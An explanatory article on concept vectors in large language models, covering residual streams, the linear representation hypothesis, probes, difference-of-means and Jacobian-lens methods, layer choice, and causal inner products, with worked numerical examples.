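# Concept vectors in large language models: finding, counting and changing the concepts in a model's activations

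## How a language model stores information as vectors

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. To do this, it turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revises that list repeatedly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, have found that many recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge, the French language or a cheerful tone, produce a regular pattern in those numbers. The pattern is itself a list of numbers, called a *concept vector*. Researchers can use it to check whether the concept is present while the model processes a text, or add it to the calculation to see how the output changes.

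Both jobs come down to a few operations on lists of numbers, and in two dimensions anyone can do them by hand.

### Vectors in two dimensions

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers, such as a = (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow that runs three units right and four up. Another vector, b = (2, 0), is an arrow that points straight right.

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0), a · b = 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. Pythagoras's theorem gives the *length* of a vector, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for a and 2 for b. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular (or "orthogonal") vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The *projection* of a onto b measures how far a reaches in b's direction.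 It is the dot product divided by the length of b, 6 / 2 = 3. So a splits into a part along b, (3, 0), and a part perpendicular to b, (0, 4).

If a doubles to (6, 8), the dot product doubles to 12 and the projection to 6, while the cosine stays at 0.6. Singh (2024) warns in *Natural Language Processing* that length biases the dot product, so a high value may mean that two vectors point the same way or only that one of them is long.

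Adding b to a gives (5, 4). This increases the projection onto b from 3 to 5 and leaves the remainder at (0, 4). Most methods for changing a concept in a running model use a version of this addition.

Real models use much longer vectors. Those in Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), have 7,168 entries, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Vectors with many entries are called "high-dimensional". The formulas stay the same, but there are 7,168 products to add up instead of two. The *latent space* of a layer is the set of all the vectors it could produce, each of which is a point in the space. It is called "latent" because these points lie between input and output, where a user never sees them. Inputs that the model treats alike produce points that are close together. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann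 and Queloz, 2025), texts about different cats form a cluster.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. If each word in "They rowed to the bank" is one token, the sentence has five *token positions*.

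For every token the model looks up a vector in a table, the token's *embedding*. At this stage "bank" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about loans. From here on, each position keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. This picture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update as two sums:

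h′ = h + attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any layer is therefore the embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. Its value at one position and one layer is called an *activation*. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each activation is a list of 7,168 numbers, so the activations for our five-word sentence contain about 3.3 million numbers.

Attention moves information between positions. At "bank", the block computes a *query* vector from the stream, and at "bank" and every earlier position it computes a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the query with each key determines how much of the corresponding value is added at "bank". Suppose, with invented numbers and considering only two positions, that the query is (2, 0), the key at "rowed" is (1, 1) and the key at "the" is (0, 1). The dot products are 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights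 that sum to one, here e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are (0, 3) and (1, 0), the block adds 0.88 × (0, 3) + 0.12 × (1, 0) = (0.12, 2.64) to the stream at "bank", most of it from "rowed". The vector at "bank" can now differ from the one in the sentence about loans. No information moves from "bank" back to "rowed". Real models run many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and rescale the scores, but the steps are the same.

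The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the model's *neurons*. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input weights and passes the result through a function that suppresses weak or negative values. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the output and adds the product to the stream. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, a neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and its fixed vector points in the direction for "in San Francisco", so the layer adds a fact that was not in the text. Real neurons are rarely this simple, and researchers disagree on whether they are the right units to study.

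A block can erase information from the stream even though it only adds to it. For example, if the stream holds (3, 4) and a block adds (−3, 0), the result is (0, 4), and whatever the first number recorded is lost. Beckmann and Queloz therefore overstate the case when they write that a block erases nothing.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the vector is that token's score, or *logit*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "They rowed to the bank", a full stop or "of" should get a high score and "account" a low one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

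A researcher can also apply the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer. This shortcut, the *logit lens*, often shows a prediction that sharpens from layer to layer, but in early layers it yields mostly noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, attributes this failure to the method's assumption that all layers use the same coordinates. In practice, a concept vector is specific to a layer, so a direction that works at layer 20 may mean something else at layer 60.

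Some of the newest open models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path into several parallel streams. Kimi K3 uses "attention residuals", which give each layer a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, with softmax weights that differ from layer to layer (*Depth Memory*, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. The plain sum still describes the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and much of the evidence on concept vectors comes from models like these.

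### What counts as a concept

"Concept" here covers far more than the meanings of nouns. *Verbalizable Representations* lists concepts found in models, including the part of speech of the current word, the length in characters of a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and the awareness of being in a test. Tone, the language of the text, and facts about the situation, such as "the user wants a summary", also count. Nobody programs these concepts in. Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict text better, and the activations tend to represent distinctions that help with prediction. People have no words for some of the distinctions a model makes.

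The number that measures how much of a concept an activation contains can also mean two things. For loudness or redness, a larger number may represent a louder or redder scene. The Golden Gate Bridge doesn't vary by degree in this way, so Beckmann and Queloz suggest that its number is better read as how salient the bridge is for the model's current prediction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

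The talk of directions so far rests on an assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*. It states that models encode concepts as directions in latent space, so that more of a concept means a larger component along its direction. In one common version an activation is approximately a sum,

h ≈ b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

where b is a constant, each v is the vector of one concept and each x is the strength of that concept at this position. Most of the x's are zero at any given moment. The list of v's can be longer than the number of dimensions if the vectors overlap a little, an arrangement known as superposition.

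The idea spread quickly after Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis is true to justify using linear methods.

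The idea that concepts are directions has known exceptions. The survey separates a strong version, that all concepts are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in several other models. Some relations also seem to have no linear form. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, apparently because the training text too rarely mentions companies and their chief executives together.

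By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always answer that the concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one concept, one model, one place in the model and one body of text. A case from the board game Othello shows why the exact concept matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of games and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear methods were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a piece was black or white, which looked like evidence against linearity. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers asked instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

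The mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, just before the unembedding, but experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has closed this gap between theory and experiment, so anyone who works with concept vectors does best to check linearity for each concept and layer they study.

### Reading a concept, using it, changing it

"The model represents truth" can mean that a researcher can tell from an activation whether a statement is true, that later layers use this information to produce the answer, or that changing the activation changes the answer. Papers switch between these claims, but each claim needs its own evidence.

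To read a concept, researchers usually fit a *probe*, a vector w whose dot product with the activation, w · h, is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. A good probe proves that the activation contains information about the concept, but not that the model uses it, because the probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a probe can read from a model's activations differs from what the model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a probe that was good at reading truth from its activations. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a long list of learned directions, called *features*. They ranked the features by how closely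 they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists from the running model flipped between 13% and 27% of its answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements that weren't used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, with about 12% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the answers. Removing them shifted the probe's reading far more than removing the shared features did, but affected the answers less.

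Reading a concept from an activation and changing it call for different vectors, even when there is no noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. An activation with two units of cat and one of happy is (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the cat vector is 2.6 instead of 2, because the happy vector contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy vector, and its dot product with the activation is exactly 2. But adding this probe to the activation adds about 1.56 units of cat and removes about 0.94 units of happy, whereas adding the cat vector would add one unit of cat and leave happy unchanged.

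Real models show the same pattern. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, from one tuned to tell the two classes of text apart to the plain difference between the classes' average activations. They compared the directions when each disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The best direction for reading a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Directions closer to the plain difference tended to work better for changing the concept.

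Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a vector added to an activation and a probe that reads one are different kinds of object. Suppose someone rewrites a model so that the first number in every activation is twice as large, and adjusts the later weights to compensate. An added vector of (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading. Park and colleagues had shown that a special choice of dot product can make the two correspond, but their result covers only the last layer.

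A vector can also change a model's behavior even when one method of reading the vector fails. *Function vectors* make a model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes cases where they did so with over 90% accuracy, although the logit lens turned the same vectors into an incoherent list of words. Such a vector may hold an instruction for later layers instead of an answer.

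A model may store a concept in several places, even if changing it in one place is enough to change the output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction reliably switched the language in which several models wrote. Removing the direction left some trace of the language, which suggests that the models also hold that information elsewhere.

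## Finding the vector for a concept

There are several ways to find the vector for a concept that already has a name, such as formality or fear of marriage. The methods that need the least computation subtract one average activation from another. Others train a small predictor on activations, or trace how a change in an activation affects the words the model produces. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, find directions that nobody has named yet. With any method, the researcher must also choose a layer and a token position, and that choice can matter more than the method.

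### Difference of means

The researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that don't, records one activation per text at the same layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = average(h with the concept) − average(h without it)

For example, suppose two activations with the concept are (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two without it are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −1, 0). The third number varies within each group but averages 1 in both, so the third number in v is 0.

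The score of a new activation, (2, 0, 4), is its dot product with v: 2 × 3 + 0 × (−1) + 4 × 0 = 6. We interpret this score by comparing it with the scores of the average activation with the concept, 11, and the average without it, 1. Since 6 is exactly halfway between them, we can't tell from the score whether this text contains the concept.

The method works best with texts in matched pairs, because whatever the two texts of a pair share cancels out. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing instructions for each concept and ran every pair on 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer to average. The method needs no training and has no settings to tune. Sadeghi and Becker found that the resulting vector is well suited to changing a concept.

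### One prompt per concept

Writing matched texts for hundreds of concepts is tedious. A shortcut uses a single prompt for each concept c and subtracts a baseline:

v = h("Tell me about c") − average of h("Tell me about w") over other words w

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used 100 other concepts as the baseline and recorded the activation just before the model's answer began. The baseline removes what all the prompts have in common, such as a request for information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a similar method to build vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, including "bread", "justice" and "orchids".

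Because this method uses only one prompt for the concept, nothing averages out the features specific to that prompt. A vector for "bread" made this way contains whatever distinguishes the start of an answer about bread from the start of other answers, which may include the expectation of a recipe. The method also works better for topics than for styles of speech, because "Tell me about sarcasm" gets an explanation of sarcasm, which may not be sarcastic.

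### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its vector from labelled activations. In the usual version, logistic regression, the probability that the concept is present is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. The concept vector is w. It stands perpendicular to the boundary that separates the two classes, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes.

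A probe can give a different answer from the difference of means on the same data. Fitting the four activations above by least squares, with label 1 for the concept and 0 otherwise, gives w = (½, ½, ½) and b = −2, which reproduces all four labels exactly. For the new activation (2, 0, 4), the probe gives ½ × 6 − 2 = 1, meaning the concept is present, whereas the difference of means gave no clear answer. The probe uses a pattern that the averages don't show, which is that the three numbers always add up to 6 with the concept and to 4 without it.

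That pattern may be an accident, because with four texts and four adjustable numbers, least squares could have matched any labels. The problem is worse in real models, where an activation has thousands of entries and a probe can fit a few hundred labels assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and judge the probe only on texts that were not used to train it. The advantage of probes is their accuracy in reading a concept.

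### Recursive Feature Machines

A linear probe adds up the evidence for a concept in the same way everywhere in the activation space. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) instead fit a more flexible predictor and then find which directions it depends on. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), alternates between two steps.

The first step predicts the label of an activation x from its distance to the labelled activations x₁, x₂, and so on, with near ones counting for more:

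f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …, where K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

The α's are weights that a regression fits to the labels, and L sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards distance. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

The second step computes the gradient of f at each labelled activation, meaning the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and replaces M with the average of the gradients' outer products:

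M = (1/n) × sum of ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Distances now stretch along the directions that affect the prediction, and the first step runs again. After a few rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most. Using outer products keeps opposite gradients from canceling. If the gradient is (2, 0) at one activation and (−2, 0) at another, their average is zero, but each outer product has a 4 in its top left corner, so the direction (1, 0) survives. However, its sign is lost. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) restores the sign by flipping the vector if its dot products with the activations correlate negatively with the labels.

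Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They published a later version, with 512 concepts, in *Science* in February 2026. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 samples and under a minute on one A100 graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

RFM reads concepts better than simpler probes on some datasets but not others. The 2025 tests on Llama-3.1-8B compared each method at its best single layer on four hallucination datasets. On HaluEval, logistic regression was right 92.8% of the time and RFM 91.6%. On a more general part of the same benchmark, RFM scored 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. On the other two datasets, RFM's lead over linear regression was smaller than the spread between random splits of the data. The evidence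 for RFM is stronger for steering, although much of its success there comes from the choice of token position.

### The Jacobian lens

The methods described so far need texts chosen for the concept. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations* uses only ordinary text and gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary at once. Each vector is the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

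The construction starts with a small change. Add a tiny vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers pass the change on, and the final residual stream at position t′, which can be t or any later position, shifts by approximately Kδ. Here K is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every number in the final vector with respect to every number in the earlier one:

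K = ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

K varies with context because it combines a general tendency to produce a word with effects specific to the text. The next step is to average K over positions t, all t′ ≥ t and 1,000 ordinary passages of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix J for each layer.

The last step brings in the unembedding. If u is a token's row in that matrix, the change δ shifts the token's score by u · (Jδ), which equals (Jᵀu) · δ (leaving aside a rescaling just before the unembedding). The J-lens vector of the token is therefore

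v = Jᵀu

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the unembedding row for "bridge" is u = (1, 0), so only the top row of each Jacobian matters. If that top row is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −1) in another, the J-lens vector for "bridge" is their average, (1, 1). The activation (0, 3) scores 3 on this vector, but 0 with the logit lens, which applies u directly to the activation.

To read a whole activation h, a researcher computes softmax(W norm(Jh)) and lists the tokens with the highest values. Here W is the full unembedding matrix and norm is the model's own rescaling. The lens needs to be fitted only once per model, which takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each passage. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough to outperform the older lenses. Fitted lenses for several open models are available in *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing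 site Hugging Face.

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J is the identity matrix, which is why its output is noisy in early layers. The tuned lens also uses a linear map for each layer, but the map is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it is the best of the three at predicting the next token and the worst at showing intermediate steps. On one question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but only word fragments before the 58% point.

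*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, attributes the tuned lens's failure to its use of regression. A regression trained on activations that contain "basketball" learns what the final layer usually holds in such cases, including everything the model goes on to infer. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off those inferences. The review attributes most of the derivative-based lens's advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of the later positions t′. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up basketball at "Jordan", but a lens that only considers the next word tends to miss this because "basketball" is unlikely to come next.

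It is less obvious that averaging should work, since an average of matrices need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the strength with which the average matrix responds to a direction d of length one into three factors:

|Jd| = a(d) × ρ_position(d) × ρ_context(d)

The factor a is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The two ρ's lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the effect remains after averaging over later positions and over contexts. A direction that raises a final number by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has a = 2 but ρ_context = 0, so the lens misses it. The lens is good at detecting information that persists from word to word, such as the topic of a document, but poor at detecting information that changes with every word, such as the part of speech.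 In four open models, J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

Tests outside Anthropic mostly support the method. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) computed J-lens vectors in 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters and added them halfway through each model. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tried. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested the J-lens for reading activations and found that the logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested. This held even after the J-lens was refitted on 150 sequences, and also on a task meant to favour it. It therefore makes sense to compare a lens fitted to a new model with the logit lens first, which takes almost no compute.

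A J-lens vector also differs from a "Tell me about" vector for the same concept. In Sonnet 4.5, the best combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance of a "Tell me about" vector, but that part had most of the effect on which concept the model named when asked.

The main restriction is vocabulary. The lens has one vector per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has none of its own. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. *Verbalizable Representations* offers a partial remedy, the *template lens*, for about 12,700 common words. Claude writes passages that break off just before the word would appear, and the average activation at the break, μ(word), goes into

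t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(word) − μ)

where μ is the average over all the words and Σ records how the numbers in the activations vary together. The formula is a difference of means with a correction for shared variation, much like the one that the least-squares probe made in the small example. When researchers exchanged the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. No swap of single-token vectors achieved this. But the template lens again relies on correlations, so like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, and it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word.

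### Choosing the layer and the token position

A text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives researchers 1,600 activations to choose from, one per token at each layer. Many studies use the last or second-to-last token and the same few layers for every concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable when they changed the token positions and layers.

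The researchers used the 512 concepts from the *Science* paper, which are fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert, and places a person might love. For each concept, they took 400 prompts that asked for thoughts on a general statement. Half began with a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt in Llama-3.1-8B's chat format ends with the same four tokens: an opening header marker, the word "assistant", a closing header marker, and a line break. They built vectors from each of these positions, added them to the model's activations as it ran, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers expressed the concept. For fears, the RFM vectors succeeded 74.5% of the time when built from the opening marker and 10.3% when built from the closing one. For moods, the closing marker worked better, with 99.0% compared to 72.5% for the opening one.

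To fix this, they choose a position separately for each layer, using whichever of the four tokens attends most to the prefix. They reason that information about the concept has to come from the prefix. The table gives the average success over the five classes of concept.

| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |
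| Difference of means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

A plain difference of means at well-chosen positions beats RFM at any fixed position. These figures are generous because the researchers tried several strengths for each question and kept the best result, but they did this for every cell.

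Attention can also supply the labels. A prefix about fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet ordinary labels give both prompts a 1. Using the amount of attention to the prefix as the label instead raised RFM's success rate to 94.8% and linear regression's to 83.5%. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the new labels lowered RFM's success rate from 83.0% to 72.5%, and matching the old labels took three times as much data.

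The best layers to use vary just as much. Attention to the prefix stood out most in layers 5 to 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was concentrated in the earlier layers of Llama-3.3-70B and the later layers of two Qwen models, so "use the middle layers" is not a safe rule. How well J-lens vectors work also depends on depth. Qwen3-8B was the one exception among the 19 models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. When the vector was inserted at 53% of the model's depth, 52% of words reached first place, compared with 98.7% at 73% depth.

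Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, since each trial means generating and judging new text. Robertson and colleagues found a way to narrow the search with little computation. At every layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of difference vectors for a concept. In the three-dimensional example, the matched differences are (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0), with a cosine of 0.89, so they point in similar directions. Layers with high average similarity were much more likely to give effective vectors. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average. The last token of the prompt was the best place to measure similarity, but vectors averaged over the response tokens worked better for steering.

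Some concepts are hard to capture with a single vector at any layer because their direction changes with context. If one question yields the difference (2, 0) and another yields (0, 2), the average (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either. Robertson and colleagues found that the more a concept's direction varied between questions, the worse their best result for it was (a correlation of −0.46). For these concepts, a separate vector for each kind of context may work better than one average.

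### When a second attribute gets into the vector

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. Suppose the third number in the example records how formal a text is, and the texts with the concept happen to be more formal, with activations (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 2). The vector becomes (3, −1, 2), and the group averages score 17 and 3, with the halfway mark at 10. A very formal text without the concept, at (1, 2, 5), scores 11 and is wrongly counted as having it. Without the formality component, the vector would be (3, −1, 0) and the text would score 1. Adding the vector with the formality component to a running model would also make the output more formal. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because the ones with the concept would still be more formal.

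Statistics computed from the same texts can miss the problem. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two groups:

SNR = |v|² / (variance with the concept + variance without it)

Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well the vector steered the model. In artificial data where the true direction was known, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. But the unwanted features in the artificial data appeared at random, so they added noise without favouring either group. A feature that accompanies the concept can instead raise the ratio. In the small example, the clean vector has a ratio of 10 / (2 + 2) = 2.5 and the contaminated one 14 / (2 + 2) = 3.5. A high ratio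 therefore shows that the difference between the groups is stable, but not what the difference consists of.

The most direct check uses texts that separate the concept from the other attribute, such as formal texts without the concept and informal texts with it. If the formal texts score high, formality has entered the vector. This only works for attributes that the researcher has thought of. To find others, it helps to see which words the vector promotes. For example, a supposed honesty vector would be suspect if its top words came from legal documents. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks all tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction, and also rebuilds the direction from a few J-lens vectors.

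Comparing many concept vectors can also reveal a component they share. Among the 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a single direction accounted for 18.4% of the variance. The logit lens linked one end of this direction to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". Subtracting the baseline could not remove this component, because its size differed from concept to concept.

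The best repair is to balance the texts, with equal formality in both groups. If that is impossible, the researcher can find a vector f for the unwanted attribute and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v′ = v − ((v · f) / (f · f)) f

If the formality vector is f = (0, 0, 1), subtracting the formality from the contaminated vector (3, −1, 2) gives back (3, −1, 0). This works only if f is clean, and f can be contaminated too. And for a concept such as legal language, formality is part of the meaning, so subtracting it would remove some of the concept.

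## Measuring how concepts relate to one another in the space

The angles and differences between concept vectors may reflect relationships between the concepts, such as "queen" differing from "king" in the same way that "woman" differs from "man", or a mammal being a kind of animal. This is hard to establish because the angle between two vectors depends on the choice of coordinates, which training does not determine, and because some of the tidiest patterns also appear in random data.

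### Word analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. With these vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen. The difference between "queen" and "king" points in roughly the same direction as the difference between "woman" and "man". This was an early sign that concepts might be directions.

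Counts of which words occur together explain why this works. Training pushes the dot product of a word's vector w and the vector c of a neighbouring word towards

w · c ≈ log(P(c near w) / P(c)) − constant

The fraction compares how often c appears near w with how often it appears overall. The constant cancels when we subtract one word vector from another, so (king − man) · c is the logarithm of how many times more often c appears near "king" than near "man". The analogy holds if "queen" and "woman" give the same ratio for every neighbour c.

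Suppose "crown" occurs 8 times as often as chance near "king" and "queen", and as often as chance near "man" and "woman". Suppose "she" occurs 4 times as often as chance near "queen" and "woman", and half as often as chance near "king" and "man". If each word's vector lists the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, first for "crown" and then for "she", then king = (3, −1), man = (0, −1), woman = (0, 2) and queen = (3, 2). Then king − man + woman = (3, 2), which is the vector for queen.

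In real text, "queen" also appears near "bee" and "chess", so the ratios of counts match only roughly. The resulting vector is often still closest to "king" itself, so the standard test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers.

Large language models show a similar pattern in their unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues tested 27 relations in LLaMA-2-7B, with 4 to 63 word pairs each, and compared each pair's difference vector with the average of the others in that relation. In 26 relations, the difference vectors aligned much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats, perhaps because parts relate to their wholes in many different ways. Tokenization also adds noise, since LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", leaving the word with no vector of its own, and the French word "est"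 shares its vector with the beginning of "estuary".

Word counts alone may not explain the pattern in these larger models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) connects the pattern to gradient descent, the training procedure, which favours some solutions over others that predict text equally well.

### Why cosine similarity has no special standing

Researchers usually compare two concept vectors by their cosine similarity. Park and colleagues argue that nothing in training gives this number a meaning. At the last layer, the model uses its activation h and a token's unembedding row u only through their dot product, u · h. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every u with Au, and replace every h with A⁻ᵀh (the inverse of A, transposed). The two changes cancel:

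(Au) · (A⁻ᵀh) = u · h

All the predictions stay the same, so both versions have the same training loss. But the cosines between vectors can change. For example, if A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), the cosine between the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.71.

Rotations are an exception because they preserve every angle. Cosines are therefore safe to use if two models count as equivalent only when one is a rotated copy of the other, but not if any invertible matrix can relate them. Yao and colleagues accordingly describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

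### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues solve this by choosing a dot product that fits the meanings of words. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be in both French and Russian. A *causal inner product* is a dot product that makes any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

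To find one, they assume that learning one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary tells us nothing about a separable concept. Knowing that the word is French, for example, gives no hint of whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much their entries vary and how they vary together.

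For example, take a vocabulary of four words in two dimensions:

- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (2, 0)
- roi = (2, 2)
- reine = (4, 2)

The gender vector, queen − king, is (2, 0), and the language vector, roi − king, is (2, 2). Their ordinary dot product is 4 and their cosine is 0.71, so they look closely related. The covariance matrix of the four words has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the language vector by this inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender vector is zero, so gender and language are perpendicular under the causal inner product. The opposite can also happen: the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product but have a causal inner product of −1.

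The choice also matters for changing a concept. Adding the gender vector (2, 0) to the final activation raises the scores of both "queen" and "roi" by 4 relative to "king", so the output also shifts towards French. If we first multiply the gender vector by Σ⁻¹, we get (2, −2). Adding this vector still raises the score of "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king".

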